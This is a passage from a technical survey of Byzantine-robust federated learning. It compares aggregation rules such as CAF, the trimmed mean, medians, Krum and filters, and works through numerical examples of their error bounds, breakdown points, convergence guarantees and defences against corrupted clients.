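With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, κ = (60/90)(1 + 10/80)² ≈ 0.84, so the error is at most √0.84 ≈ 0.92 times the standard deviation of the honest updates along the direction in which they vary most. When ε is small, κ is close to 6ε and the error bound is close to 2.4σ√ε. The √ε rate is the best possible. The bound is fairly loose in easy cases. For the previous section's example of ten one-dimensional clients, two of them corrupted, the bound is 1.63, while the more damaging of the attacks tried there caused an error of 0.56.

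The paper that defined κ also gives a rule with a slightly better constant, 4 instead of 6. The server checks every set of n − f clients and averages the updates from the set whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, there are about 17 trillion sets, so the rule is mainly useful for showing how little accuracy CAF gives up to be fast.

CAF's guarantee differs from the statistical one in two ways. It bounds the error relative to the average of this round's honest updates, which may be far from the true mean. And λ_max(S) is the top eigenvalue of the covariance of the vectors the honest clients sent, which can be far larger than the top eigenvalue for the distribution they came from.

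### Simple rules with and without the factor √d

Published results on the older rules seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues report that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can all have an error of order σ√(εd), a factor √d worse than a filter. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) give the same three rules coefficients that do not contain d, and note that they have removed the dimension factor found in earlier analyses.

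Both results are correct because they use different measures of how much the honest updates vary. Zhu and colleagues compare the error with the top eigenvalue of the updates' covariance. In *Fixing by Mixing*, κ multiplies the trace of the covariance, which already contains the missing factor of d if the updates vary equally in every direction.

The trimmed mean shows where the trace comes from. It handles each coordinate separately, and its squared error in each is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates in that coordinate. Summing over the d coordinates bounds the total squared error by κ times the sum of these variances, which is the trace of the honest updates' covariance matrix.

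*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the exact constants for the older rules. Its version of Krum uses n − f neighbours. The last three columns of the table give κ for 100 clients.

| Rule | κ multiplies the | κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAF | top eigenvalue | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
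| Trimmed mean | trace | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | trace | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median | trace | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | trace | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 |

CAF's formula above simplifies to the one for the trimmed mean. CAF's only proven advantage over the trimmed mean is therefore that the same number multiplies a smaller quantity.

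That advantage can be real. Suppose there are very many clients, the honest updates have independent normal noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and a tenth of the clients send an enormous value in every coordinate. The median of each coordinate moves to the 56th percentile of the honest values, an error of 0.14 in each coordinate. Over a million coordinates, the error vector has length 140. CAF's error is at most 0.92, since the top eigenvalue is 1.

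In the table, the coefficients of the medians and Krum also level off at about 4 and 6 as corrupted clients become rare, whereas those of CAF and the trimmed mean approach zero. A median differs from the mean whenever the honest values are lopsided, even without an attack. Krum returns a single client's update, including all its noise. *Fixing by Mixing* fixes this by averaging neighbouring updates before aggregation. That step belongs with the results on clients whose data differ.

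### What freedom from dimension is worth with a hundred clients

The comparison of 140 with 0.92 assumed very many clients. With 100 clients, 10 of them corrupted, the 90 honest updates are far too few to reveal that their distribution has variance 1 in every direction. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, use a theorem from random matrix theory for this situation. For n normal vectors with unit variance in each of d coordinates, the top eigenvalue of their covariance is at most about (1 + √(d/n))², plus small corrections. For 90 vectors and a million coordinates, this is

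(1 + √(1,000,000/90))² ≈ 11,300.

The trace is about 1,000,000. Using the top eigenvalue instead of the trace therefore reduces the bound on the squared error about 88-fold, not the millionfold one might have hoped for. The bound on the error itself falls from about 919 for the trimmed mean to about 98 for CAF.

No distribution could make the gain much larger. Ninety vectors vary around their own average in at most 89 directions, so at least one of those directions accounts for at least 1/89 of the total variance. In general, the gain cannot exceed the number of honest clients minus one, however many parameters the model has.

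CAF guarantees that the attack adds an error of at most 98. That is large, but no larger than the noise the server would have had anyway, because the average of the 90 honest updates is itself about √(1,000,000/90) ≈ 105 away from the true mean. More generally, for noise of this kind, once d is much larger than n, the guaranteed error is about √κ times the honest average's own noise. For 100 clients, that is a quarter of the noise with one corrupted client and six times the noise with 40.

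An attacker's shift can still do more harm than honest noise of the same length, because the attacker can put all of it into the most damaging direction. The honest noise points in a random direction, and its component along any direction fixed beforehand is only about 0.1.

Suppose the ten corrupted clients all send the same vector, 350 away from the honest mean. They are closer to that mean than the honest clients are, so a distance check doesn't flag them. They shift the average by 35 and create a variance of 0.09 × 350² ≈ 11,000 along their direction. CAF records the plain average in its first pass and then correctly removes all ten corrupted clients. But the top eigenvalue of the remaining honest updates is about 11,300, slightly larger than in the first pass. CAF keeps the pass with the smaller value, so it returns the plain average with the attack still in it. The shift is some 300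 times the honest noise along that direction. CAF works as intended against the cruder attack from a distance of 1,000, which creates a variance of 90,000.

Filters with a fixed threshold have the opposite problem when vectors are scarce. Anderson and Phillips tested a standard filter on 500 normal points in 500 dimensions, with 10 percent corrupted. The filter was set for a top eigenvalue of about 1.7, but clean data of that size has one of about 4, so it kept pruning good points. Its average error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. After they added the √(d/n) term to the threshold, the error fell to 1.07, close to the roughly 1.05 that the honest points alone would give. With 200 points, the same correction reduced the error from 17.1 to 1.7.

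These results are encouraging, because the corrected filter came much closer to the honest average than any worst-case bound guarantees. Anderson and Phillips got similar results with several kinds of corruption. But they knew the honest covariance in these tests, and their largest ratio of dimensions to points was about 25. With a million parameters and 100 clients, the ratio is 10,000. When they had to estimate the scale of the honest data, a robust estimate from earlier work was often too low, and the filters then failed badly because even clean data could not pass the threshold.

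All of these calculations assume noise that is equally strong in every direction. If honest updates vary mostly along a few directions, the stable rank is small and the server can estimate their mean much more accurately from a hundred clients. For example, if their covariance has a trace of 1,000 and a top eigenvalue of 100, the average of 90 honest updates is off by only about 3.3, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion. The sampling term is then about equal to the attack term, √(100 × 0.1) ≈ 3.2. The value of the guarantee in deep learning therefore depends on how the variance of real updates is spread across directions, which a proof cannot establish.

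### Misjudging the number of corrupted clients

CAF and the trimmed mean both require f, or at least an upper bound on it, as an input. Chen and colleagues analysed what happens when the server is configured for f̂ corrupted clients and the true number is f.

If f̂ is too small, the error can be unbounded. A trimmed mean set up for 9 corrupted clients out of 100 drops the nine largest and nine smallest values in each coordinate. If ten corrupted clients each send a huge number M, one of those values remains and moves the average of the 82 remaining values by about M/82. Chen and colleagues prove only that some rules fail in this way. The medians are not affected because they don't use f̂.

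CAF tolerates a guess that is somewhat too low, but it also fails if the guess is less than half the true number of attackers. Suppose the server sets f̂ = 4 and ten clients send M. CAF records the plain average and then reweights, which removes the ten attackers and leaves a total weight of about 89. This is below the stopping point of 100 − 2 × 4 = 92, so the loop ends and CAF returns the plain average, which the attackers have shifted by M/10.

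Overestimating the number of corrupted clients is safe but reduces accuracy. A rule designed for 40 corrupted clients out of 100 has to stay close to the average of every group of 60, even if all 100 are honest. Chen and colleagues show that the rule's coefficient, measured against the trace, cannot be below f̂/(n − f − f̂), and that a suitable rule comes within a factor of 84 of this bound. If 10 of 100 clients are corrupted, the minimum coefficient is 0.125 when the server assumes 10, 0.29 when it assumes 20, and 0.8 when it assumes 40.

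Some of this penalty is unavoidable if the server is to be safe, because the number of corrupted clients varies between rounds. If a tenth of all clients are corrupted and the server draws 100 at random, more than 10 of them will be corrupted in about 42 percent of rounds, and more than 20 in fewer than one round in a thousand. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds the same asymmetry for two newer rules and suggests setting f̂ to the largest number the rule can withstand. But by the formula of Chen and colleagues, preparing for 49 corrupted clients when there are 10 makes the minimum almost ten times as large as it needs to be.

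The penalty may be milder in practice. In Anderson and Phillips's experiments, the performance of the best algorithms depended little on the assumed fraction, as long as it was at least the true one. The trimmed mean got worse as the assumed fraction increased, because that fraction determines how much data it discards.

A server can also avoid guessing the corrupted fraction. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, run the same algorithm for a series of assumed fractions, from the highest it can handle down to almost zero. Each answer has an error bound that holds if the assumed fraction is at least the true one. The server picks the smallest fraction whose answer differs from the answer for each larger fraction by no more than the sum of their two error bounds. The error of the chosen answer is at most about three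 times the bound for a server that knew the true fraction.

However, the server must be able to calculate those guaranteed errors, which requires σ under bounded variance. Jain and colleagues prove that no method works if both ε and σ are unknown. Their example takes the ninety zeros and ten threes and replaces the 3 with any number the attacker chooses. If the ten clients are corrupted, the right answer is 0 and the honest variance is 0. The right answer is a tenth of the chosen number if everyone is honest, and the server can't rule this out without a limit on σ. CAF can work without σ only because the server supplies f.

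### Breakdown points

No reasonable rule can have a breakdown point above one half. If half the clients are corrupted, they can send copies of the honest updates, all shifted by the same huge vector, and the server cannot tell which half is genuine. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt note that this limit applies to every rule whose output shifts by the same vector when all the updates do.

Most of the rules here have a breakdown point of one half or very close to it. The threshold filter and CAF both reach one half. Zhu and colleagues list the same value for the coordinate-wise median and, if the server trims enough, for the trimmed mean. The geometric median tolerates nearly half, according to *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (2020), and Krum's limit on f is almost the same. The exception is the no-regret version, which is proved only up to one third. Zhu and colleagues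 leave the breakdown point undetermined for the variants with the best error rates in their federated setting, including those that use bucketing.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error is finite. With 49 corrupted clients out of 100, CAF's κ is about 3,700, which allows an error of up to 61 times the honest clients' standard deviation along the worst direction.

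## What is proved about a whole training run when clients hold similar data

The guarantees for a single round assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. This is true in the first round, because the initial model has not been fitted to the clients' data. Every later model depends on that data and on corrupted updates that the attacker chose after seeing the data. A proof about a whole run has to account for this dependence and for small errors that add up from round to round. Most of the results below assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so their gradients differ only by chance.

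### A bound for every model at once

Suppose each of n clients holds m data points and reports the average gradient over them. For a model fixed in advance, the one-round theorem gives a small bound on a filter's error that holds except with some probability p. But an attacker who influences training might steer it toward one of the rare models where the bound fails. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires the bound to hold for all models simultaneously.

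The usual proof covers the set of possible models with a fine grid. If gradients change smoothly, a bound that holds at the grid points implies a slightly weaker bound between them. The grid needs up to (1 + D/γ)^d points, where D is the diameter of the set, γ is the grid spacing and d is the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues use γ = 1/(nmL), where nm is the total number of data points and L limits how fast gradients change. With D = L = 1, 1,000 clients, 500 data points each and 10,000 parameters, this comes to about 10^57,000 points, and the one-round theorem must hold at all of them.

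The allowed failure probability p at each point is then about 10^−57,000, and log(1/p) is about 131,000, or 13 times d. How much this weakens the one-round bound depends on where log(1/p) appears in it. In the basic analysis of the filter, the sampling error is √(d log(d/p)/(nm)), where log(1/p) multiplies d, so using the grid changes d to d². The sharper analysis by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia adds log(1/p) to d instead, and the sum stays proportional to d up to a logarithmic factor.

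### The error that remains after many rounds

Zhu and colleagues assume that the set of models is bounded and convex, and that the loss on every data point is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. They also assume that, at every model, the covariance of the gradients on single data points has a top eigenvalue of at most σ². The covariance of a client's average gradient over m points then has a top eigenvalue of at most σ²/m. In the main theorems, clients report after every step.

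Let Δ be the bound on the aggregation error that holds for all models. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction, each round shrinks the distance to the best model by a fixed factor and adds an error of at most Δ/L. Later rounds shrink earlier errors along with the initial distance, so the accumulated error never exceeds 2Δ/λ.

A loss that is convex but not strongly convex can be almost flat near its minimum, and old errors fade slowly there. If the server stops after a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ, the final loss exceeds the minimum loss by at most about 16Δ times the distance from the starting model to the minimizer.

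The guarantee is weaker for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks. After enough rounds, at least one of the models produced during training has a gradient not much longer than Δ. The theorem does not identify that model or show that its loss is low. It also assumes a smooth loss, so it does not strictly cover the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained in their experiments. Those networks use ReLU units, whose gradient jumps when the input crosses zero.

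These proofs combine a bound on the gradient error with a standard analysis of gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that these two parts can be handled separately for robust rules in general. Doing so loses only a constant factor in the final error if clients report full gradients. The paper also uses this separation to apply faster training methods from the theory of inexact gradients.

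The table gives the rates for strongly convex losses, omitting logarithmic factors. The last two columns show their values in units of σ for ε = 0.1, m = 500, n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Rule | Remaining error | Proven breakdown point | Corruption term | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | √(εd/m + d²/(nm)) | 1/2 | 1.41 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | √(εd/m + d²/(nm)) | 1/2 | 1.41 | 14 |
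| Filter, basic analysis | √(ε/m + d²/(nm)) | 1/2 | 0.014 | 14 |
| Filter with bucketing | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | undetermined | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Lower bound for any rule | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | 1/2 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

The filter's corruption term is a hundred times smaller than the median's, but this barely improves the guarantee in the basic analysis, because both rules have the same sampling term of 14. The filter's guarantee is clearly better only when the d² is removed from the sampling term.

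Even then, the corruption term exceeds the sampling term only if εn > d, meaning there are more corrupted clients than parameters. For a deep network, the sampling term is always larger, and it exceeds σ whenever the model has more parameters than the clients have data points in total. Such bounds are too loose to explain why deep networks learn well even when all clients are honest.

### Why more rounds cannot remove the corruption term

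The lower bound comes from a training problem that amounts to estimating a mean. The loss on a data point z is the squared distance between z and the model, so the best model is the mean of the distribution. A client's gradient reveals only the average of its m points. The server learns that average from the client's first report, so later rounds give it no new information.

The argument that ruled out an error better than √ε in a single round also applies here, with the outliers in the data instead of the updates. Suppose honest data points are all zero except for about one in 4,700, which lies 23σ away. With 500 points per client, one client in ten holds at least one such outlier. The server cannot tell whether these clients are honest or corrupted, and the two possible means differ by about 0.005σ. Giving each client more data helps because a single outlier then moves the client's average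 less.

### Removing the factor of d²

Zhu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to change the filter's threshold so that it contains d log d + log(1/p) instead of d log(d/p). This reduces the sampling term to √(d log d/(nm)), apart from the logarithm from the grid.

The other remedy, bucketing, also removes the log d. The server splits the clients at random into k buckets, averages the updates in each one and filters the averages. Averages have lighter tails than individual updates, so the filter can estimate their mean with more confidence. (Bucketing can also help hide individual updates from the server.)

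Both remedies weaken the proven breakdown point. The retuned threshold multiplies ε by unspecified constants greater than 2, so the guarantee holds only up to some ε below one half. With bucketing, one corrupted client can corrupt a whole bucket. The theorem sets k = 2εn + log(1/p), which in the example gives about 204 buckets of five clients for p = 0.01. About 40 percent of the buckets contain at least one corrupted client, although only 10 percent of the clients are corrupted. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the bucketed versions did worse than plain filtering.

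The proofs of these improved rates also have a gap. The grid argument requires p to be about 10^−57,000, and the formula for k then gives about 131,000 buckets, but there are only 1,000 clients. Zhu and colleagues choose k for a single model and do not increase it for the grid. The retuned filter has the same problem, because its one-round bound holds only while log(1/p)/n is small. As written, the argument works only if clients outnumber parameters by a logarithmic factor, so it does not establish the table's figure of 0.14 for bucketing.

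Yin and colleagues close the gap with a stronger assumption, that gradients have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Under this assumption, they prove that a filter achieves the rate √(ε/m) + √(d/(nm)), multiplied by √log(nmDL), for ε up to one quarter. The proof does not require more clients than parameters. With D = L = 1, the logarithmic factor raises the sampling term in the example from 0.14 to 0.51, which is still far below 14.

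Federated clients usually take several local steps before reporting, and less has been proved about this case. Zhu and colleagues extend the strongly convex result to H local steps by assuming that the top eigenvalue of the covariance of whole updates is at most of order η²σ_H²/m, where η is the step size. They work out σ_H only for mean estimation, where it is at most of order Hσ. The bound on the remaining error could therefore grow in proportion to H.

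### Small biases that repeat

So far, each client has computed its gradient from all of its data. In practice, clients use small random batches, and an attacker can hide in the fresh noise these add every round.

In the earlier attack that the threshold filter accepts, a tenth of the clients send 3 and shift the average by 0.3 each round. With 100 clients and an honest variance of 1, honest noise moves the average by only about 0.1 per round in random directions, so over 400 rounds it adds up to about 2. The bias always has the same sign, so it adds up to 120.

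When the loss is strongly convex, the model settles where the slope of the loss balances the bias. For a bias b and curvature λ, this point is b/λ from the best model and has an excess loss of b²/(2λ). A hidden bias of order σ√ε therefore adds about εσ²/λ to the loss, and this excess becomes large when the loss is nearly flat.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no method without memory can do better than this order in general, however long it trains. The paper's σ² bounds the trace of the noise covariance. The result covers every method whose output stays the same when the clients' identities are reshuffled in each round. All the rules described so far, including the filters, are of this kind.

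In the earlier example of ninety zeros and ten threes, more rounds do not help the server decide whether the threes are honest if client identities are shuffled. A server that knows which client sent each value can soon tell, because after 100 rounds honest clients that send 3 one time in ten average about 0.3, while the corrupted ones average 3.

The median's error on skewed data also repeats in every round, even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26, so a server that uses the median is off by 0.24 each time. They also trained on handwritten digits with each class half as common as the one before. Without an attacker, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached only 75 percent accuracy, which is the share of the data in the two most common classes.

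### Client momentum and tracking

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is client momentum. Each client keeps a running average of its own gradients and reports that average:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ.

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds and cuts the variance of the honest reports to a tenth or less. It does not shrink the attack, because the corrupted clients send the same value every round. In the example, the honest reports now have a variance of at most 0.1, while the corrupted clients still report 3 and push the total variance to about 0.9. This exceeds the filter's threshold, which has fallen to about 0.28, so the filter now acts. The attacker can switch to a smaller bias, but must keep shrinking it as the honest noise shrinks.

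Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes and momentum, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order σ√((1/n + ε)/T). This bound approaches zero as T grows, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The theorem holds for any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most a constant times ε times the spread of the honest reports. CAF meets this condition, but the theorem measures spread by the trace, so the bound does not reflect the filter's advantage in high dimensions.

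Centered clipping pulls every report to within a set distance of the previous round's result before averaging. Its guarantee is proved for ε up to 0.1, with a constant of 4,000. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) gives an attack that evades this rule by using the momentum vector the server broadcasts.

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) put the memory on the server instead in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, adds up each client's gradients over a short window and a long one. It then finds a client whose sum is close to those of more than half the clients, and permanently removes any client whose sum is too far from that one. The differences between honest clients' sums grow in proportion to the square root of the window's length, whereas a constant bias grows in proportion to the length. After 100 rounds of the example,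 honest sums differ by about 10 and the corrupted ones are off by 300.

This method tolerates any corrupted fraction below one half, but it assumes that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one. For noise of equal strength in every direction, that distance grows with √d. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the assumption rules out even Gaussian noise, and that permanently removing a client is risky. Allen-Zhu and colleagues answer the first objection in a footnote, saying that sufficiently light tails would also suffice, with additional logarithmic factors.

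Both remedies require the corrupted clients to stay the same throughout the run. If the attacker can control a different set in each round, the lower bound for methods without memory applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Registration alone may not be enough when training a phone keyboard model, because the server draws new clients each round and any one phone may report too rarely to build a useful history.

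The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues never vanishes, even though the error in Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Karimireddy and colleagues assume independent noise in every round, as if clients kept collecting new examples. When a client has m fixed data points, its gradient deviates from the true gradient partly because of which points it holds, and averaging over rounds does not remove that part. Momentum can therefore suppress batch noise, but the term √(ε/m) remains.

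### Getting past saddle points

A small gradient does not guarantee a good model. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss decreases in some direction. Ordinary gradient descent usually moves away from such a point, and adding small random perturbations speeds this up.

Yin and colleagues show how corrupted clients can prevent training from escaping a saddle point. If the loss curves downward at rate h, the gradient at a distance r from the saddle is about hr. An attacker who can shift the aggregate by Δ can cancel or reverse this gradient wherever r is less than Δ/h, so training behaves as if the saddle were a local minimum.

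The algorithm ByzantinePGD uses nudges large enough to leave this region and tries several times. It judges success by how far the model then moves rather than by the loss, which corrupted clients could misreport. The final gradient is at most 4Δ, and the downward curvature there is at most of order Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5), up to a logarithmic factor. No algorithm that relies only on gradients with error Δ can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a downward curvature below √Δ/2.

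The curvature bound is weak for a large network. It has a constant of 1,900, which Yin and colleagues did not try to improve. The downward curvature of an L-smooth loss can never exceed L, and with a million parameters the bound improves on this trivial limit only if Δ is below about 10^−15. The result does show that repeated, larger nudges can defeat this attack in principle. SafeguardSGD also escapes saddle points, by adding Gaussian noise to every step.

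### When most clients are corrupted

Once half the clients are corrupted, no aggregation rule can work from the updates alone. Zhao and Wan note in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) that if only a fifth of the clients are honest, the corrupted clients can form four more clusters of updates that look as plausible as the honest one.

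A server that holds a small clean dataset can use it to tell which cluster is genuine. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in a later paper with the same title, use the clean data only in directions where the clients' updates are untrustworthy. The server filters out clients until fewer than p directions have suspiciously large variance. It then uses the gradient from the clean data along the p directions with the largest variance, and the average of the remaining clients' updates in all other directions.

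This saves a lot of clean data. With 50 clean points and 100 parameters, the clean gradient alone has an error of about σ√(100/50) = 1.4σ. Restricted to five directions, its error is σ√(5/50), or about 0.32σ. If the corrupted clients are a random selection, the total error is of order

σ(1/√N + 1/√m)/√(1 − ε),

where N is the number of clean points. It is somewhat larger if the attacker can choose which clients to corrupt. Liu and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both cases.

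The theorem requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to d/(1 − ε), so a model with a million parameters needs at least five million clients if a fifth of them are honest. With that honest share, the theorem also requires p to be above 40, but Liu and colleagues used p = 5 in their regression tests. In those tests, which had 400 of 500 clients corrupted and 50 clean points, the method matched older clean-data methods at 20 parameters and beat them at 50 and 100. The corrupted clients sent random noise or reversed their gradients, and neither attack adapts to the defence.

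The attacker must also not know the clean data. Zhao and Wan point out that an attacker who knew it could reflect half of the updates through the clean mean, creating two clusters equally far from that mean. The clean data is harder to keep secret over a whole run than in one round, because the server computes each new model partly from the clean gradient and sends that model to every client.

### Corrupted updates and corrupted data

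All the attackers so far can send any vector. A weaker attacker can only corrupt the data on its clients, which then follow the training procedure. Earlier work found similar guarantees on the training loss against both kinds of attacker. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that corrupted updates can harm generalisation, the model's performance on new data, more than corrupted data can.

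A training algorithm is stable if changing one honest training example changes the trained model's loss only slightly. A stable algorithm performs about as well on new data as on its training data. One analysis studies stability for convex losses when the server averages the n − f updates whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue. Corrupted data adds instability of order f/(n − f), while corrupted updates add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the clients are corrupted.

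The proof uses a one-parameter problem that works with 15 clients, five of them corrupted. Five honest clients have gradient −1 and five have +1, so the correct average is 0. The corrupted clients all send 2. The ten values at +1 and 2 have a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the honest ten, so the server picks those ten and gets an average of 1.5. The corrupted clients also watch the honest updates. If one training example changes, they switch to very large values, which the server discards, and the parameter barely moves. Changing one example therefore changes the result of the whole run. Clients that only corrupt their data cannot do this, because they commit to a dataset before training starts.

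On specially constructed data, the gap between training loss and loss on new data is exactly proportional to this instability. The ratio of the gaps under the two kinds of attack is at least of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). For 15 clients, this expression equals 2 when five are corrupted and about 3 when seven are. Honest clients have very different data in this construction, so the size of the difference between the attacks when their data are similar remains unknown from this result. When fewer than one third of clients are corrupted, Boudou and colleagues have only numerical evidence that the attacks differ in this way.

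One suggestion is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client show that it computed its update from data it had committed to earlier, without revealing that data. An attacker could then only corrupt the data, but the server would still need a robust aggregation rule to handle that.

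## What is proved when clients hold different data

When honest clients hold different data, neither momentum nor records of past reports can separate them from corrupted clients. For example, someone who types in two languages sends an unusual update every time, as an attacker may. Most guarantees for this setting therefore include an error that remains however long training lasts.

### An honest minority can look like an attack

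Suppose ten clients report on one parameter, and f = 2 of them are corrupted. Eight send 0 and two send 5. If the two that sent 5 are corrupted, the honest average is 0. But the corrupted clients may instead be two of the eight that sent 0, trying to outweigh two honest clients whose data give 5. The honest reports are then six 0s and two 5s, with an average of 1.25 and a variance of 4.69.

The server receives the same ten numbers either way. In the first case the honest variance is zero, so any rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ must return exactly 0. That answer is wrong by 1.25 in the second case, which gives

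κ ≥ 1.25² / 4.69 = 1/3.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove the general lower bound κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), where f of the n clients are corrupted. For 100 clients, this minimum is about 0.01 with 1 corrupted client, 0.125 with 10, and 2 with 40.

CAF returns 0 for these ten reports because its first reweighting removes the two clients at 5. If those two clients were honest, the model never learns from their data.

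The same example applies to training if each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and that client's optimum, which is 0 for eight clients and 5 for two. A client's gradient is the parameter minus its optimum, so the server can calculate every optimum from the first round of gradients, and later rounds add no information. The best model for the honest clients is either 0 or 1.25, depending on which clients are honest. Any value the server returns is at least 0.625 away from one of these, so in one of the two cases the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at least 0.625² ≈ 0.39.

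Tracking each client's updates over many rounds doesn't help, because the same two clients send 5s in every round whether they are honest or not. Collecting more data on each client doesn't help either, because the disagreement between clients isn't sampling noise.

### How far clients differ

Two limits, G² and G_cov², describe how much the honest clients' full gradients differ when computed at the same model. G² limits the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean, which is the trace of their covariance matrix. G_cov² limits their variance along any single direction, the largest of which is the matrix's top eigenvalue. Both limits must hold at every model.

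The lower bound for training is

squared gradient ≥ (G²/4) · f/(n − 2f).

The bound comes from *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) by Allouah, Guerraoui and others, and Gaucher and colleagues restate it. With f = 2, n = 10 and G² = 4.69, it gives 0.39, so the example above is a worst case. For small f, the bound is of order (f/n)G².

An upper bound of the same order is available for any rule whose κ is of order f/n. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with full gradients and step size 1/L reaches a squared gradient of at most

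4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T

after T rounds if the loss is L-smooth, where ℓ₀ − ℓ* is the excess loss of the starting model. The server returns the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest, so unlike in some of the earlier results it knows which model the guarantee is about. If clients compute gradients on small batches and send momentum, a similar bound holds on average, with 36κG² as the lasting term.

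These orders omit large constants. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, the trimmed mean's lasting error is at most 3.4G², while the lower bound is 0.03G². The upper bound can be too loose to guarantee that training improves the model. If clients disagree so much that the average gradient of the untrained model is already shorter than 1.8G, the untrained model satisfies the bound.

Records of clients' past behaviour can't improve on this order. Gaucher and colleagues point out that gradient descent with a good aggregation rule matches the lower bound up to a constant without using clients' identities.

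### A filter for clients that take local steps

Phones usually take many training steps before they send an update, and the models of clients with different data drift apart during those steps. Suppose half the clients have the loss x²/2 and the other half 9(x − 1)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 0.9. If every client trains to its own optimum, the server averages 0 and 1 and gets 0.5, even with no attacker.

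Data and Diggavi (2020) believe their paper, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, gave the first analysis that combines local steps with protection against corrupted clients. In each round, the server picks K clients, and each takes H local steps and reports the total change. The server divides each report by the step size to recover the sum of the client's H gradients, then filters these sums with an existing algorithm for robust mean estimation. The analysis assumes that fewer than a quarter of the participating clients are corrupted.

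The analysis makes two main assumptions. The gradient on a single data point lies, on average, within a squared distance σ² of its client's full gradient, which limits the trace of the batch noise. And every client's full gradient lies within a fixed distance of the average over all clients. Call that distance G_max. It is at least as large as G, because G limits only an average over clients. (Data and Diggavi write κ for G_max.)

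For a non-convex loss, the average squared gradient eventually falls to at most 4.5Γ, where

Γ = 11Hσ²/b + 36H·G_max² + C(ε + ε′)H·[ (75σ²/(bε′))(1 + 4d/(3K)) + 84·G_max² ].

Here b is the batch size, C is an unspecified constant, and ε′ is a margin that the proof needs, with ε + ε′ at most one quarter.

The term 36H·G_max² remains even if ε = 0. For H = 1 it alone allows a squared gradient of 162G_max², or an average gradient almost 13 times as long as the largest difference between any client and the average. Some lasting error can actually occur, because the theorem lets the server choose the K clients in any way, and it could pick the same unrepresentative ones every time. Drift also leaves an error, but a small one at the theorem's step size of 1/(8HL). In the example with the two kinds of loss, the model would settle at about 0.89 instead of 0.9. If all clients take part, compute full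 gradients and report after every step, ordinary gradient descent has no such error, but the version of the theorem for full gradients still allows 120G_max², so that part of the bound is slack in the proof.

The factor 1 + 4d/(3K) is worse. CAF's designers tested their filter on a network with d = 431,080 parameters, for which the factor is about 5,750 when K = 100. The factor remains even when there is no attack, because (ε + ε′)/ε′ is never below 1.

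A simpler argument avoids the factor d/K. The variance of the honest reports along any direction can't exceed their total variance, which by assumption averages at most H²σ²/b per client. Setting aside the few noisiest honest clients then gives a bound of order H²σ²/(bε′) that holds with high probability. Data and Diggavi also bound the variance in each direction by the total variance, but then multiply by d/K to allow for the small number of reports, so in effect they count the dimensions twice. Without the factor, the bound would still depend on d, because σ² is itself a trace, a sum over all d coordinates. Data and Diggavi cite a result in which σ grows like √(d log d) for gradients with light tails.

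The guarantee can also fail by chance. Over T/H rounds, the probability of failure is at most

(T/H) · exp(−ε′²(1 − ε)K/16).

With K = 100, ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.15, the bound on the failure probability is 0.88 for one round and above 1 for two, so the theorem gives no guarantee beyond one round. Keeping the bound at 1 percent over 1,000 rounds requires about 9,100 participating clients per round. Data and Diggavi have in mind servers that sample a few thousand. Their theorem for full gradients holds with certainty and contains neither d nor σ.

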